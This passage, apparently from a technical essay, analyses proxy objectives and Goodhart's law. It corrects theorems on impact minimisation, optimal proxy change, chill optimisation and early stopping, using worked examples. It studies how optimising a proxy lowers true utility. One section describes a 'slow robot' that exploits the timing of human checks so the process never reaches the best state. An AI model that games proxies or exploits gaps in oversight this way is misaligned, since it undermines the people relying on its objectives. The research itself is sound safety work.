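Theorem 3 applies to an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned feature only where this frees resources for the proxy. The human names the J features with the highest sensitivities, which must be strictly higher than all the others. The proxy is true utility with the unmentioned features frozen at their present values:

û(s_J) = u(s_J, s_K⁰),

where s_J stands for the named features and s_K⁰ for the present values of the rest. With two named features, the example gives revenue plus engagement plus 12. The theorem guarantees that, within some neighbourhood of the present state, every efficiently reachable state with a higher proxy value also has higher true utility.

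To see why, let r_i be the resources that a small move adds to feature i, negative if it takes resources away. The change in true utility is then approximately the sum of σ_i · r_i. An efficient robot doesn't take resources from an unmentioned feature and leave them unused, so the sum of the r_i is approximately zero or more. Suppose for simplicity that no named feature falls. Every unit of resource moved between features then goes from one with a lower sensitivity to one with a higher sensitivity, so true utility rises. The errors in these approximations grow with the square of the distance moved, so over a short enough distance they are smaller than the gain.

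The NeurIPS reviewer took the theorem to mean that small uphill steps still lead uphill if one follows only the few steepest directions. That reading seems right, and it also explains the word "neighbourhood". Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this may be part of why optimisation tends to work out well in the short term. People write objectives that represent their wishes fairly well in circumstances close to the present.

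The same thesis tightens the definition of efficiency given earlier. That definition compares how close states stay to the start in every feature, including those the proxy names. Suppose the proxy is the sum of engagement and revenue, and the robot raises engagement from 4 to 6, leaves revenue at 2 and lowers diversity to 4.90 to do so. The earlier definition accepts this because any alternative with the same proxy value has to change revenue. But raising revenue to 4 and leaving engagement alone would give the same proxy value of 8, with diversity at 5.66. Hadfield-Menell compares only the features the proxy leaves out, so the robot has to change them as little as it can for a given proxy value, however much it changes the others.

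### Repeating the step

Proposition 4, which gives the speed limit mentioned earlier, combines these short improvements into a sequence. If the neighbourhood from Theorem 3 extends at least v·h, true utility is higher at the next check. The human can then recompute the sensitivities and choose new features.

The neighbourhood shrinks as the sensitivities approach each other. If two features in the example differ by d and the robot raises the lower one at the expense of the higher, true utility rises until they are equal and then falls. It returns to its starting value when the two features have swapped values, at a distance of √2·d from the start. Improvement is therefore certain only if v·h is less than √2·d. When v·h is 0.3, improvement is no longer guaranteed once the two features are within about 0.21 of each other, and the human must then check more often or switch the robot off.

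A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even if every movement is reversible. It matters because the proxy is reliable only near the state for which the human built it, and between updates the robot keeps following the proxy after it has stopped being reliable.

Even with very frequent checks, the process can end short of the best state, because a human who can name two features has no clear choice once the three most sensitive ones are equal. Suppose the robot starts at (2, 4, 6, 6) and takes resources only from diversity. Revenue, engagement and diversity then meet at about 4.62 while well-being is still at 6. True utility is 19.86, which is 0.14 below the maximum. The process cannot close this gap because doing so would require taking resources from well-being and dividing them among the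 other three features, at once or in turn, and the theorem does not cover such a step.

### Holding the rest fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is impact minimisation, in which the robot must not change any unmentioned feature. By Proposition 2, the proxy û defined above then equals true utility at every state the robot can reach. This follows directly from the definition, and the NeurIPS reviewer thought it more a definition than a theorem. But it rules out proxy failure, whichever features the human names and however fast the robot moves.

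In the example, diversity and well-being use 72 of the 100 units, so a robot that may change only revenue and engagement has 28 to divide between them. It raises both to 3.74, which brings true utility to 19.48, and then stops because it may not take resources from the other two features. Without the restriction, optimising the same proxy would have lowered true utility to about 14.1.

The guarantee also depends on the proxy weighing the named features correctly. Cross and colleagues' warning about wrong trade-off rates also applies within the part of the frontier that an impact-minimising robot can reach. If the proxy rewards revenue almost exclusively, the robot uses nearly all of the 28 units for revenue and lets engagement fall towards zero. True utility then ends close to 17.3, below its starting value of 18.

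Another reviewer objected that keeping unmentioned features constant is often undesirable. If a tree grows nearby and the proxy omits its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. This problem doesn't appear in the feature model because only the robot can change features there. One could instead require each unmentioned feature to be what it would have been without the robot, which would let the tree grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that measures impact in roughly this way. But under this requirement the robot must predict what would happen if it didn't act, and Proposition 2 no longer holds as stated, because the frozen values in the proxy go out of date as the tree grows.

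Either version requires the robot to protect features that nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is fundamentally difficult, since the set of such features is presumably large and unknown.

### Pairing the most and least sensitive features

Proposition 5 combines both remedies in a method called optimal proxy change. At every check, the human names the most and least sensitive features, breaking ties arbitrarily, and the robot holds everything else fixed.

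The list includes the least sensitive feature because the robot needs a source of resources. In Theorem 3, the robot could take resources from unnamed features, so the human named only the features that should receive them. An impact-minimising robot can take resources only from named features, and taking them from the least sensitive one reduces utility the least.

If the robot finishes each trade before the next check, the example runs as follows.

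| Round | Features traded | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (2, 4, 6, 6) | 18 |
| 1 | revenue and diversity | (4.90, 4, 4.90, 6) | 19.80 |
| 2 | engagement and well-being | (4.90, 5.10, 4.90, 5.10) | 19.996 |
| 3 | revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 4.90, 5.10) | 19.998 |
| 4 | diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

In the first round, engagement and well-being use 52 units, which leaves 48 for revenue and diversity, or 24 each. Both features therefore end at √24, or about 4.90. This round also puts the 8 idle units to use. The process reaches the exact maximum because the example is symmetrical. In general it would only approach the maximum.

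### The proof of convergence

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume u is concave (it never rises above any of its tangents) and c is convex (it never falls below any of its tangents). They also assume both have continuous second derivatives.

The proof has three steps. True utility never falls from one round to the next (Proposition 2), so its values converge, as they do across checkpoints in chill optimisation.

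The next step is to show that any state s* with this limiting value uses up all resources, so c(s*) = 0, and has the same sensitivity α for every feature. The argument is that otherwise another round would push true utility above its limit.

It remains to show that such a state is best. Let s′ be any other feasible state. Since c is convex and c(s′) ≤ 0 = c(s*),

Σ (s′_i − s*_i) · ∂c/∂s_i(s*) ≤ c(s′) − c(s*) ≤ 0.

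Since u is concave, and each ∂u/∂s_i at s* equals α times ∂c/∂s_i,

u(s′) − u(s*) ≤ Σ (s′_i − s*_i) · ∂u/∂s_i(s*) = α · Σ (s′_i − s*_i) · ∂c/∂s_i(s*) ≤ 0.

So no feasible state is better than s*. The main paper swaps u and c in both of these lines, so the inequalities don't follow as printed. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), and Hadfield-Menell's thesis both have u and c in the right places.

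### Curvature and smoothness

The last step of the proof is sound, but it needs all three assumptions about u and c.

Concavity fails when features are worth much more together than apart. Suppose a school divides 10 units of money among instruments x, music teachers y and reading z, and true utility is xy + x + y + 3z. Spending everything on reading gives a utility of 30. Each unit moved from reading to instruments alone, or to teachers alone, lowers utility by 2. Yet spending 5 on instruments and 5 on teachers gives 35. A process that trades only two features at a time, and only when the trade raises utility, can't get from the first allocation to the second.

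Convexity fails when larger amounts of a feature use fewer resources per unit. Suppose true utility u is the sum of three features, each feature uses resources equal to its square root, and the resource limit is 3. At (1, 1, 1) all sensitivities are equal and u is 3, but putting all the resources into one feature raises u to 9. A human who takes equal sensitivities as a sign of success would stop at (1, 1, 1), the state with the lowest true utility on the frontier.

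Comparing sensitivities can miss an improvement when utility is not smooth, as when it depends mainly on the weakest feature. Let true utility u be the lowest of three features plus a tenth of their sum, with 9 units to divide among them. At (2, 2, 5), u is 2.9. Raising any single feature adds only 0.1 per unit, because another feature is still at 2, so u is equally sensitive to all three. No trade between two features increases u. The best state is (3, 3, 3), where u is 3.9, and getting there means raising both weak features together.

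The concavity assumption can be weakened to require only that some smooth transformation of u, with positive slope everywhere, is concave. Such a transformation keeps the ranking of states and multiplies all sensitivities at a state by the same number, so the human names the same pairs and the robot makes the same trades. The S-shaped function used earlier meets this weaker condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume Compactness, but the proof does not need it, because finite lower bounds and a convex, strictly increasing cost function already ensure that a best feasible state exists.

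### Why converging utility is not enough

The middle step of the proof has a gap. True utility may approach its limit without reaching it, so the process may only come close to s*, where another round would supposedly produce the decisive gain. The model also doesn't specify how much of a trade the robot must complete before the next check.

A slow robot can exploit this. In one run of the example, the state starts on the frontier at (3.46, 4, 6, 6) and the human pairs revenue with diversity. The robot begins slowly, so diversity has fallen only to 5.95 by the next check. Well-being is now the least sensitive feature, so the human pairs revenue with it instead. The robot begins slowly again and lowers well-being to 5.925. Diversity is then the least sensitive once more and falls to 5.9125. The alternation continues, with each step about half as long as the one before. Diversity and well-being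 both approach 5.9, revenue approaches 3.79, and true utility converges to about 19.59. The sensitivities in the limit are clearly unequal, and the process never reaches the best state, where true utility is 20.

This robot breaks none of the rules. Each of its paths would eventually have led to the proxy's maximum, but the human always changes the proxy before the robot gets there. Proposition 5 is therefore false as stated and needs a further condition on the robot's progress.

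The sensitivities become equal in the limit if, in every round, the robot achieves at least some fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the gain that the trade could yield. The total gain over all rounds is finite, so the available gain must shrink to zero. If the process kept returning near a state with unequal sensitivities, where no lower bound prevents the trade, the available gain there would stay above some positive amount, which is a contradiction.

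*Analyzing and Improving Greedy 2-Coordinate Updates for Equality-Constrained Optimization* (Ramesh, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023) shows how fast this can go for a smooth function of n variables whose sum is fixed. At each step, the method changes only the variables with the largest and smallest partial derivatives, by equal and opposite amounts. If every feature uses the same amount of resources per unit, this is the same pairing as in Proposition 5. The method also covers the content-recommendation example if we measure each feature by the resources it uses, as long as no feature gets close to zero.

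They prove that each step multiplies the shortfall from the optimum by at most 1 − 2μ/L, where L limits how quickly the derivatives can change and μ measures how steep the function remains away from its optimum. For a function of n features that curves equally in all directions, each step removes at least 2/n of the shortfall, which is half of it with four features and 2 per cent with a hundred. The result holds for steps proportional to the difference between the two derivatives and for trades that the optimiser completes, both of which rule out the slow robot.

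### Features at their lower bounds

The proof also does not account for the lower bounds. If a feature matters little, it may well be at its minimum in the best state, with a lower sensitivity than the rest, and equal sensitivities are then the wrong target.

The pairing rule can get stuck in such a case. Suppose well-being cannot fall below 7, perhaps because users would leave, and the system starts at (2, 4, 5, 7), where u is again 18. Revenue is the most sensitive feature and well-being the least. In the first round, the 6 idle units go to revenue, which rises to 3.16 and brings true utility to 19.16. Well-being is still the least sensitive feature but cannot be lowered, so the human keeps naming the same pair and nothing changes. Dividing the available resources equally among revenue, engagement and diversity would raise each to 4.12 and true utility to 19.37.

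The obvious repair is to skip features that are at their lower bounds when choosing where to take resources from. The test for a best state then becomes that all features above their bounds have the same sensitivity α, and those at their bounds have a sensitivity of α or less. The last step of the proof still works, because every other feasible state has at least as much of each feature that is at its bound, and resources put into those features yield at most α per unit.

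This repair may leave the process very slow. A feature just above its bound still counts as a source, although it can be lowered only slightly. Ramesh and colleagues show that such a step can make arbitrarily little progress, and that several of these steps in a row can involve the same feature. They couldn't rule out that the number of wasted steps grows exponentially. LIBSVM, a widely used machine-learning package, relied on a rule of this kind up to version 2.7.

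They also analyse an older rule that avoids the problem by choosing the pair with the largest estimated gain, given how far each feature can still fall. With n features and a function that curves equally in all directions, each step removes at least 1/(n − 1) of the shortfall, or about 1 per cent for a hundred features. Finding the best pair is slow if features have both upper and lower bounds. With lower bounds alone, as in the feature model, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of features.

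### What the human has to know

Theorem 3 and Propositions 4 and 5 assume that someone can calculate sensitivities. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this requires both the true utility function and the cost function, and that people who had the true utility function could simply give it to the robot. Neth makes much the same objection.

The reviewer is right that the assumption is strong, but rather than the whole of u, the human needs to know only the ranking of sensitivities at the present state and how true utility depends on two features while the others stay fixed. Mistakes about the ranking are fairly harmless, because trading any two features cannot lower true utility if the robot holds everything else fixed and the proxy is correct for the pair. Ramesh and colleagues cite an earlier result that the shortfall still shrinks on average when the optimiser picks the pair at random.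 For a function that curves equally in all directions, though, the guaranteed rate drops from 2/n to 1/n² per step. With a hundred features, halving the shortfall could take about 7,000 random trades, compared with 35 well-chosen ones.

Mistakes about the trade-off within a pair do more damage. Suppose the system has reached (5, 5, 5, 5), and the human gives the robot a proxy that gives revenue twice the weight of engagement. The robot raises revenue to 6.32 and lets engagement fall to 3.16, so true utility drops from 20 to 19.49. Further rounds with equally bad weights may keep the system away from the best state indefinitely, and the scheme would not reveal this to the human, who never checks whether true utility has fallen.

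## When repeated stopping and rebuilding reaches the optimum

Optimal proxy change specifies which proxy to use next, whereas people using chill optimisation have to try to build a better one themselves. But a stop gives them some information about what was wrong with the old proxy, and under suitable assumptions they can use that information to reach the best feasible state.

### What a stop reveals

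Suppose the state was moving in direction d when true utility began to fall. Then ∇u · d < 0 at that state, where the gradient ∇u lists how much true utility gains from a small increase in each feature. This inequality shows only that the features that fell lowered utility by more than the features that rose increased it. It doesn't give the gain from any single feature.

A stop is most informative if true utility is a weighted sum of the features, u = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, because the weights are then the same in every state. Only their proportions matter, so we can take them to be non-negative and to add up to 1. A stop rules out every weighting under which the last move would have been neutral or an improvement. This always includes the current proxy's weighting, since the proxy was still rising.

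In the two-feature example, let p be the weight on happiness and 1 − p the weight on beauty. The true value of p is 0.5, but nobody knows this. The run from (3, 3) with happiness as the proxy stopped at (3.585, 3), where a further small gain in happiness would have lowered beauty by 1.5 times as much. People can infer from the stop that p < 1.5 × (1 − p), so p < 0.6. They could therefore have ruled out proxies with a higher p before the second round described earlier, and these are exactly the proxies that achieved nothing in that round.

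Suppose people can now measure beauty and try the middle of the remaining range, p = 0.3. This time the judge only compares the end of the run with the checkpoint. Maximising 0.3x + 0.7y leads to (2.585, 3.807), where true utility is 6.39, lower than the 6.585 at the checkpoint. Losing 1 unit of happiness evidently outweighed gaining 0.807 units of beauty, so p must be above 0.447. Maximising the proxy with p in the middle of the new range, at about 0.523, gives a true utility of 6.641, only 0.003 below that of the best feasible state.

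### Cutting planes

With n features, the possible weightings form a region with n − 1 dimensions, and each stop cuts off part of it along a flat surface. Cutting-plane methods, a family of optimisation algorithms, choose each question so that the answer removes a large part of the region. The simplest uses the region's centroid, or centre of gravity. *Convex Optimization* (2014) credits it to Levin and Newman, who discovered it independently in 1965.

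For chill optimisation, the method would be:

1. Begin with all possible weightings.
2. Use the centroid of the remaining weightings as the proxy.
3. Raise this proxy until the judge finds that true utility is lower than at the checkpoint, then return to the checkpoint.
4. Remove every weighting under which that move would not have lowered true utility, and go back to step 2.

*Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) states an inequality that Grünbaum proved in 1960: if a flat cut passes through the centroid of a convex region, or leaves the centroid on the discarded side, the remaining part has at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63 per cent. Each stop discards the centroid, so it removes at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the remaining weightings.

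This limits the number of stops. Suppose the judge reacts only when true utility has fallen by more than ε per unit of distance. A mixture of 1 part true weighting and ε parts of any other weighting then also predicts a fall, because the other weighting can add at most ε to the slope. No stop can remove these mixtures. They form a copy of the original region, shrunk by a factor of ε/(1 + ε) in each of its n − 1 dimensions. Since every stop leaves at most 63 per cent of the volume, and the copy must always fit into what is left, the number of stops is at most

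2.18 · (n − 1) · ln(1 + 1/ε).

With ε at 0.01, this allows 30 stops for four features and 996 for a hundred. Making the judge ten times as sensitive adds only 15 stops for four features.

Finding the centroid is difficult when there are many features. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) says it is generally harder than the problem the method is meant to solve. But *Saddle-Point Problems* notes that exact centroids take little computation in up to three dimensions, which is enough for four features, and that cuts through approximate centroids still remove a constant fraction of the volume. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) shows that if a cut misses the centroid by r standard deviations of the region, at most a fraction 0.63 + r of the volume remains. A proxy that is a tenth of a standard deviation off would still remove at least 27 per cent.

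### Runs that end without a stop

A limit on the number of stops does not guarantee a good final state. A proxy can reach its own maximum while true utility is still rising, as happened earlier with the proxy x + 0.8y. The judge then has no reason to object, and people learn little.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by giving the judge a larger role. In their model, an agent carries out a series of tasks for a person whose general preferences it doesn't know. For example, the owner of a self-driving car may tell it to park, but would object if it boxed in the neighbouring cars. If the agent's behaviour is worse than the best possible by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour. The agent then rules out every weighting of the preferences that doesn't fit the demonstration. With d unknown weights, the number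 of surprises is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), even if an opponent chooses the tasks.

Their cut has the same form as the one above, with the demonstrated behaviour in place of the checkpoint. Unlike a checkpoint, which is only the best state so far, a demonstration shows what the best option is. In chill optimisation, no objection means only that things have not become worse.

People can make up for this with deliberate tests. When a proxy reaches its maximum on a smooth frontier, and no feature is at its lower bound, a small move along the frontier barely changes the proxy but may raise or lower true utility. Either result cuts the region of remaining weightings through its centroid and removes at least 37 per cent of it. If people always test the direction in which the remaining weightings differ most, the region shrinks to the true weighting, and the proxy's maximum approaches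 the best state. Amin and colleagues also find that choosing the tests helps a great deal. An agent that can design its own tasks needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), because each demonstration halves the uncertainty about every weight.

All this assumes fixed weights. Repeated stopping and rebuilding still works for the S-shaped version of true utility, but it fails if the value of one feature depends on the level of another. For example, music teachers are worth more to a school with instruments, so what people learned about the weights before the school bought instruments may be wrong afterwards.

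### Optimising with comparisons alone

An optician can find the right lenses by asking whether each one is better or worse than the last. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, mention this example and prove that such comparisons are enough to optimise a well-behaved function, even if it isn't a weighted sum. Stated for true utility, they assume the following:

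- True utility is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least τ.
- Its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
- People can set every feature to any value, with no resource limit.

The algorithm picks one feature at random, finds the best value for it while the others stay fixed, and repeats. To find the best value, people can start with an interval that contains it and repeatedly halve that interval. Each halving takes two comparisons, in which they compare the midpoint with the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along. If one of these points is better than the midpoint, they keep the half that contains it. Otherwise they keep the middle half.

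If the judge makes no mistakes and each search is accurate enough, every search reduces the expected shortfall from the optimum by at least about a fraction τ/(4nL). For a function that curves equally in all directions, the theorem guarantees that the expected shortfall falls to 1 per cent of its initial size after about 3,200 comparisons if there are four features, or about 99,000 if there are a hundred. These figures are much higher than necessary, because one accurate search per feature would be enough for such a function.

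The judge may also make random errors. Suppose the judge's impression of each state contains Gaussian noise, so that nearly equal states are hard to tell apart. After T comparisons, the shortfall is at most about n^1.5/√T, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √(n/T) in the worst case, whether the judge compares states or gives noisy numerical scores. Numerical scores therefore don't make the shortfall shrink faster than comparisons do as T grows.

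A resource limit can leave this algorithm stuck, because it searches over one feature at a time. At (4, 2) in the two-feature example, the limit prevents raising either feature alone, and lowering either one reduces true utility. Letting the second feature use whatever resources the first one frees solves this. True utility along the frontier is then x + log₂(20 − 2^x), which has a single peak. Ten comparisons narrow the range of x from a width of 4.25 to 0.13, and true utility at the midpoint of that range is at most about 0.003 below the maximum. Jamieson and colleagues leave the general problem with constraints open.

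Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021), in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*, prove a result for bounded convex sets of feasible states. Their judge indicates only whether utility rises or falls in a given direction, which is nearly what Neth assumes, except that people choose the direction. At each state, people ask about n perpendicular directions and use the answers to narrow down where the gradient points. Once they know this precisely enough, they can discard the states on the downhill side, because utility is concave and so none of those states is better than the current one. They then enclose the remaining states in an ellipsoid and repeat the process from its centre.

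The number of questions grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of features. Let R be the radius of the feasible set and L the steepest slope of true utility. The theorem's upper bound for bringing true utility within 0.01 · R · L of its maximum is about 72,000 questions for four features and 45 billion for a hundred. A school district that gets one verdict a year could not use this method even with two features. But the result shows that the method can converge when the only feedback is "better" or "worse".

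### Features that nobody can vary

Neth notes that chill optimisation may not reach a global optimum. The results above suggest that people's inability to deliberately vary some of the features that matter is a more serious obstacle than the judge's limited knowledge.

Varying a feature is easier than measuring it. A school can add an hour of science without knowing how much science its pupils have learned, and the judge can then say whether their education has improved. Both comparison methods work this way. They need a control that has the same effect each time, but they don't need to measure the feature. In the two-feature example, people who can't measure beauty could still reach the best state if they could move resources into it and back.

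If beauty is stuck at 3, however, no number of comparisons will move the process past (3.585, 3). It then finds the best state the available controls can reach, which may be far from the best feasible state.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a stop when they don't know about a feature that matters. Suppose three features matter equally, but people know of only two, x and y. A run raises x by 2, lowers y by 1 and lowers the third feature by 2, so true utility falls by 1. People will attribute the fall to y and conclude that y is more than twice as important as x. This rules out the correct, equal weighting of x and y, so every later proxy will give y too much weight.

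People can sometimes detect that they have missed a feature. If x and y both rise and true utility still falls, no weighting of the two can explain the fall, so the region of possible weightings is empty. People then know that a feature is missing (or that the judge is wrong), but they still have to find out which feature.

### How wrong the next proxy can be

The new proxy doesn't have to be correct to be useful. Fronsdal, in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, derives a condition on the angle φ between the gradients of the proxy and true utility at the present state. If C is the greatest curvature of true utility, a step of length ℓ in the direction of the proxy's gradient raises true utility whenever

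cos φ > C · ℓ / ‖∇u‖.

For very short steps, any angle below 90 degrees is good enough. Longer steps need a better proxy, because the direction that increases true utility can change before the step ends.

In a small experiment, Fronsdal trained a neural network on only ten noisy data points. The proxy was the network's error on those points, and the true objective was its error on new data. For the first ten passes through the data, the angle was below 90 degrees and both errors fell. The angle then exceeded 90 degrees, and the error on new data began to rise.

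The condition also shows when repeated rebuilding will work in a smooth problem without constraints. The longest step the condition allows raises true utility by at least cos²φ · ‖∇u‖²/(2C). With a proxy that is 80 degrees off, the guaranteed gain is only 3 per cent of that with a perfectly aligned one, but it is positive wherever the gradient isn't zero. If every new proxy is within 80 degrees and true utility has an upper limit, the gradient must therefore approach zero. For a concave function, this means that true utility approaches its maximum. If the angles approach 90 degrees, the gains can shrink so quickly that true utility stalls well below its maximum.

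### Trust regions

Using that condition directly requires the gradient of true utility, which people don't know. Trust-region methods find a suitable step length by trial and error. Engineers use them when the real objective is slow to evaluate, for example because it requires a long simulation. They build a model of the objective that is quick to evaluate, optimise it within a limited distance of the present state, and check the result against the real objective.

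Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente (2006), in *Global Convergence of General Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithms*, analyse a version for objectives whose slopes nobody can calculate. In simplified form, and with true utility as the objective, it works like this:

1. Build a model m of true utility around the present state, and choose a radius Δ.
2. Find the step of length Δ or less that raises the model most.
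3. Evaluate true utility at the new state, and divide the actual gain by the gain that the model predicted.
4. If this ratio is above a threshold, such as 0.1, accept the step and keep or enlarge the radius.
5. If the ratio is too low and the model may be inaccurate within the radius, stay where you are and improve the model.
6. If the ratio is too low although the model is accurate for a region of that size, stay where you are and reduce the radius.

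Chill optimisation treats every decline as a reason to look for a better proxy, but in a trust-region method, a decline may also mean that the proxy was good and the step was too long.

The table shows a run along the frontier of the two-feature example, starting at (2, 4), where true utility is 6. The model is the straight line that matches the slope of true utility at the current state. The radius starts at 2, halves after each rejected step and stays the same after each accepted one.

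| Change in x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| 2 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.585 | 0.78 | accepted |
| 3 to 4 | 0.333 | −0.585 | −1.75 | rejected |
| 3 to 3.5 | 0.167 | 0.034 | 0.20 | accepted |
| 3.5 to 3 | 0.151 | −0.034 | −0.22 | rejected |
| 3.5 to 3.25 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 0.29 | accepted |

After six evaluations, true utility is 6.640, which is 0.003 below the maximum. The first step overshoots the peak and lands on a state with the same true utility as the start. A judge who compared only those two states would find nothing wrong, but the ratio shows that the predicted gain of 1.5 did not occur.

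### The fully linear condition

To guarantee convergence, the model must be "fully linear". For every step s of length Δ or less from the present state x, it must satisfy

‖∇u(x + s) − ∇m(x + s)‖ ≤ κ₁Δ and |u(x + s) − m(x + s)| ≤ κ₂Δ²,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are constants that stay the same throughout the run. The model does not have to be a straight line. It has to be about as accurate as a tangent would be, so that halving the radius halves the permitted error in slope and quarters the permitted error in value.

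Conn and colleagues prove that the gradient of the objective converges to zero if:

- the objective has a limit on how good it can get, and its gradient changes at a limited rate
- people can always make the model fully linear in a limited number of improvements
- the curvature of the models stays bounded
- the radius grows only when it is small compared with the slope of the model.

Without the last condition, they prove only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

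The proof relies on the predicted gain shrinking in proportion to the radius Δ, while the model's error shrinks in proportion to Δ². If the slope isn't zero, the error becomes negligible compared with the gain once Δ is small enough, and the step must succeed. The radius therefore can't shrink to nothing while the slope stays large. Each successful step then adds at least some fixed amount to the objective, which can't go on for ever, so the slope can't stay large.

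The algorithm also has a safeguard for when a proxy reaches its maximum without a stop. When the model looks almost flat, people must make it fully linear on a region whose radius is comparable to the remaining slope. Only then can they take the flatness as a sign that true utility is near a peak.

The theorem covers unconstrained problems. It guarantees a state where the slope of true utility is zero, but that state may not be the best one unless true utility is concave. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods for Convex-Constrained Optimization* (2021) extends the approach to convex sets of feasible states, which is closer to the proxy problem.

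### What a trust region needs beyond a judge

Trust-region methods need two things that Neth does not assume, and the first is knowing how much true utility rose. Conn and colleagues let people accept any step that improves the objective, however slightly, as long as the model is fully linear. But people still need the ratio of actual to predicted improvement to decide whether to shrink the radius, and they can't calculate it if they know only that true utility rose.

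The other is a proxy that they can make as accurate as they like near the present state. The proxy x in the two-feature example isn't fully linear with any fixed κ₁ because it leaves out beauty. It gives beauty a slope of 0, whereas true utility has a slope of 1, and shrinking the region doesn't reduce this error.

Fitting a linear model of n features requires measuring true utility at n + 1 states, which is a lot if each measurement takes a year. *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun, 2026) describes a method that reuses earlier evaluations, so each step needs only one or two new ones. The number of evaluations needed to bring the slope below ε grows at most in proportion to n²/ε², or n/ε² if the method works on a few randomly chosen directions at a time.

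They also show that errors in the evaluations limit how close the method can get to the optimum. The smallest slope it is guaranteed to reach is proportional to the square root of the error. Halving that slope therefore requires cutting the error to a quarter, which takes about sixteen times as many ratings if each evaluation is an average of independent ratings.

### Refining a reward when its ambiguity matters

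In reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping test to decide when people need to learn more about the true reward. The procedure, sketched in an appendix to their paper, assumes an "oracle" that takes a proxy reward and returns a better one, with a smaller bound on the angle between the new proxy and the true reward. These bounds must shrink towards zero with repeated calls to the oracle.

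1. Start with a random policy, a random proxy reward and a bound of 90 degrees.
2. Find the direction that raises the proxy fastest.
3. If the stopping test fails for that direction, ask the oracle for a better proxy and a smaller bound, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, move in that direction as far as possible, and return to step 2.
5. End when no direction raises the proxy.

(The published pseudocode compares the wrong quantities in step 3 and does not recalculate the direction after a call, so these steps follow the explanation in the text.)

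This approach is attractive because people consult the oracle only when the next step could lower true utility under some reward within the bound, so true utility never falls.

Karwowski and colleagues claim that the procedure always ends at the best policy for the true reward, but their proof has a gap. They assume that it can't end anywhere else, when it can also end at a policy that maximises the current proxy but not the true reward. In the earlier example, an agent makes a single choice between A, B and C, starting with equal probabilities. If the true rewards are 4, 5 and −9, the oracle can first return proxy rewards of 2, −1 and −1 with a bound of 65 degrees, because the angle between the two sets of rewards is 63.7 degrees. The fastest direction leads to always choosing A and easily passes the test. No direction from there raises the proxy, so the procedure ends with a true utility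 of 4, although always choosing B would have given 5.

The fix is to keep calling the oracle until the bound is small enough to prove that no other policy could be better. By the theorem behind the stopping test, this holds when the proxy's slope from every other policy to the present one is at least sin θ times the steepest slope. In the example, this requires a bound of 60 degrees or less, so the procedure would have called the oracle again before stopping at A. If the true reward has a single best policy, the bound eventually becomes small enough.

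The appendix reports no experiments and does not explain how to build the oracle, beyond suggesting that people could estimate the angle with a resource-intensive method of evaluating the true reward. Comparisons between policies could in principle be used instead. A policy's true utility is linear in its occupancy measure, so the cutting-plane argument applies, with the unknown rewards as the weights. Each judgement that one policy is worse than another removes part of the set of possible rewards. The centroid of the remaining set can serve as the next proxy, and its largest angle to any remaining reward is the new bound. Even for a small problem such as the ten-by-ten grid mentioned earlier, the limit derived above allows about 4,000 stops at ε = 0.01.

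## The procedures compared on one problem

Chill optimisation, optimal proxy change and early stopping rest on different assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from the procedure or from the information people put into it. This section applies all three to one invented problem, from the same starting point. The problem adds a third feature to Neth's two-feature example.

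True utility is u = x + y + z. In a school, x, y and z might be pupils' ability in reading, maths and science, on scales where a negative number means very little ability. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30 and no feature is below −5. The process starts at (3, 3, 1), where u is 7 and 12 of the 30 units of resource are unused. The school tests only reading and maths, so the first proxy is x + y. In the best feasible state each feature uses 10 units, which puts all three at about 3.32 and u at about 9.97.

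### The results

If nobody intervenes, maximising x + y drives z down to −5. The other two features end near 3.91 and true utility near 2.81.

For chill optimisation, suppose that the optimiser is efficient and the judge watches continuously. The optimiser divides the idle units equally between x and y and reaches the frontier at about (3.81, 3.81, 1), where true utility is 8.61. From there, lowering z slightly raises x + y by only a seventh as much, so true utility starts to fall and the judge stops the run. If nobody can measure z, the process stays at this state. No proxy built from x and y can improve on it, because x and y are already equal and shifting resources between them lowers true utility.

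Optimal proxy change can continue from the same state if people can measure z. The features now use 14, 14 and 2 units of resources, so z is seven times as sensitive to extra resources as x or y. Trading x against z gives (3, 3.81, 3), with a true utility of 9.81. Trading y against x then raises true utility to 9.92, and trading x against z again raises it to 9.96. Each trade halves the gap between the largest and smallest resource shares, so true utility approaches 9.97.

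The early stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues was designed for policies, but the proof of its main theorem needs only that both objectives are weighted sums of the same coordinates. The rule therefore also works here, with features as the coordinates. The proxy has weights (1, 1, 0) and true utility has weights (1, 1, 1), which are 35.3 degrees apart. If people know this angle, the rule stops the run once the proxy's slope falls below 58 per cent of the steepest slope. The slope is at its steepest until the run reaches the frontier, where it drops to 10 per cent, so the rule stops the run there, at 8.61. Any assumed upper bound on the angle between 5.8 and 90 degrees would give the same result. A bound as low as 1 degree would be harmful, because the run would continue until true utility was about 6.33, below its starting value.

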